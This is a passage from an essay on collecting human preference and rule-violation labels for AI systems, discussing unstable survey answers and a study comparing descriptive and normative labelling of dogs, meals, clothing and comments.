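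This instability does limited damage, because a person can have a considered view about some cases and not others. She may believe that a patient who would gain 20 years should come before one who would gain 5, but have no view about two patients whose claims are close. Her answers to the close case will vary because she has little to express. The fault then lies in requiring her to answer and modelling her answer as a firm preference. It would be useful to know whether people change their answers on the same pairs they would leave to a coin flip, but none of these surveys both repeated its questions and offered that option.

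Researchers still use these answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) draws on 45 comparisons from each of 19 food-rescue participants and on kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues helped collect. The participants gave those answers years ago, and some may no longer agree with them.

### Seeing a feature and finding a violation

All of these people knew they were judging who should get something, but many labels come from workers who only describe what they see. A developer later turns those descriptions into decisions. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking for the decision directly.

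They wrote four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in a block of flats and comments on a forum. Each code banned three features, so a dog broke its code if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code they collected 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition.

In the *descriptive* condition, people did not see the code and only said whether each of the three features was present. If they ticked any of them, the researchers counted a violation. In the *normative* condition, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should agree.

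The descriptive method produced more violations than the other method in all four settings. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two methods gave significantly different results on 38 per cent of the items, and on 63 per cent of those that people disagreed about most.

A gap of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose 55 per cent of people tick a banned feature for a dog, but only 40 per cent say the dog breaks the code. A system that follows the majority will ban the dog if it uses the first set of answers and admit it if it uses the second.

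Part of the gap could be mechanical, since a person with three separate boxes to mark has three chances to record a violation by mistake. But people who judged the rule were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. For example, calling a medium-sized dog large could make its owner lose their home if the label decides whether they broke a rule.

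The researchers also told people the purpose without showing them the code, for example that it was to find features that affect whether clothes would suit an office or school. The gap remained in every setting. For meals and dogs, knowing the purpose did not significantly change the descriptive labels.

*Study*, a news release from the MIT institute IMES, quotes the senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that people would label features differently "if they knew those features would be used for a judgment". The experiment supports the narrower claim that people answered differently when they made the judgement themselves, while a general description of the purpose was not enough to change their answers.

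The difference carried over to models trained on the two kinds of label. Those trained on descriptions were less accurate at predicting people's judgements of violations and more likely to find violations where people had not. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from discarding at least half of the data. The researchers chose items in which a banned feature could arguably be present, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection of photographs, though borderline items are the ones people appeal about in practice.

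The normative labels are the right target for a system that takes over decisions people used to make. They are not automatically fairer, because leniency towards a dog's owner may be hard on the neighbours. But a developer who wants a stricter system should choose that openly, rather than get one by accident after asking workers to describe dogs without telling them that somebody would be enforcing a rule.

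### When knowing the use improves a label

Knowing how their answers will be used helps most when it leads people to answer the question the AI will face. Telling people only that their answers will train an AI is even vaguer than the purposes Balagopalan and colleagues described, so it will probably do little. For example, a worker who labels comments for a forum's filter should see the forum's rule, learn that the filter will delete comments that break it, and say whether each comment should be deleted.

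People also need to see what the AI would do with their answers. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study caught errors in the models learned from their answers because they saw the weights and the disputed cases. A developer can show all of this fairly easily when there are eight factors. With hundreds of factors, she could show people a few decisions that follow from their answers and ask whether they accept those decisions.

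The form also has to let people express doubt. If the only options are A and B, someone who wants a coin flip can't answer accurately, even when told how much depends on the choice. Some people will also object to the options themselves. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the case of algorithms that assign pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. For example, a parent who wants better schools can't say so by ranking the existing ones.

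People who know their choices will train an AI can give less accurate labels when they stand to gain from the result. Lee and colleagues think it virtually impossible for participants in their system to benefit from strategic answers, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems too confident, because the manager of a large food pantry could easily improve her pantry's rank in nearly every decision, whatever the donation, by giving extra weight to pantry size. Nobody reported such behaviour, and other people's votes would dilute its effect.

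Participants thought some groups had a better claim to decide than others. On average they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. The donors agreed that they should have the least say, since they aren't involved once the food has left. The people who eat the food had no vote because the study didn't include them. They know things about travel, timing and need that the participants couldn't have learned from any explanation of the algorithm.

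Finally, a developer should ask people again after a few days, and ask anyone whose answer has changed why. If the person has learned something or settled on a principle, the later answer is the better label. If she keeps switching and can't give a reason, explaining the algorithm further is unlikely to produce a firm preference, and the AI should leave that choice to a lottery or to someone accountable for it.
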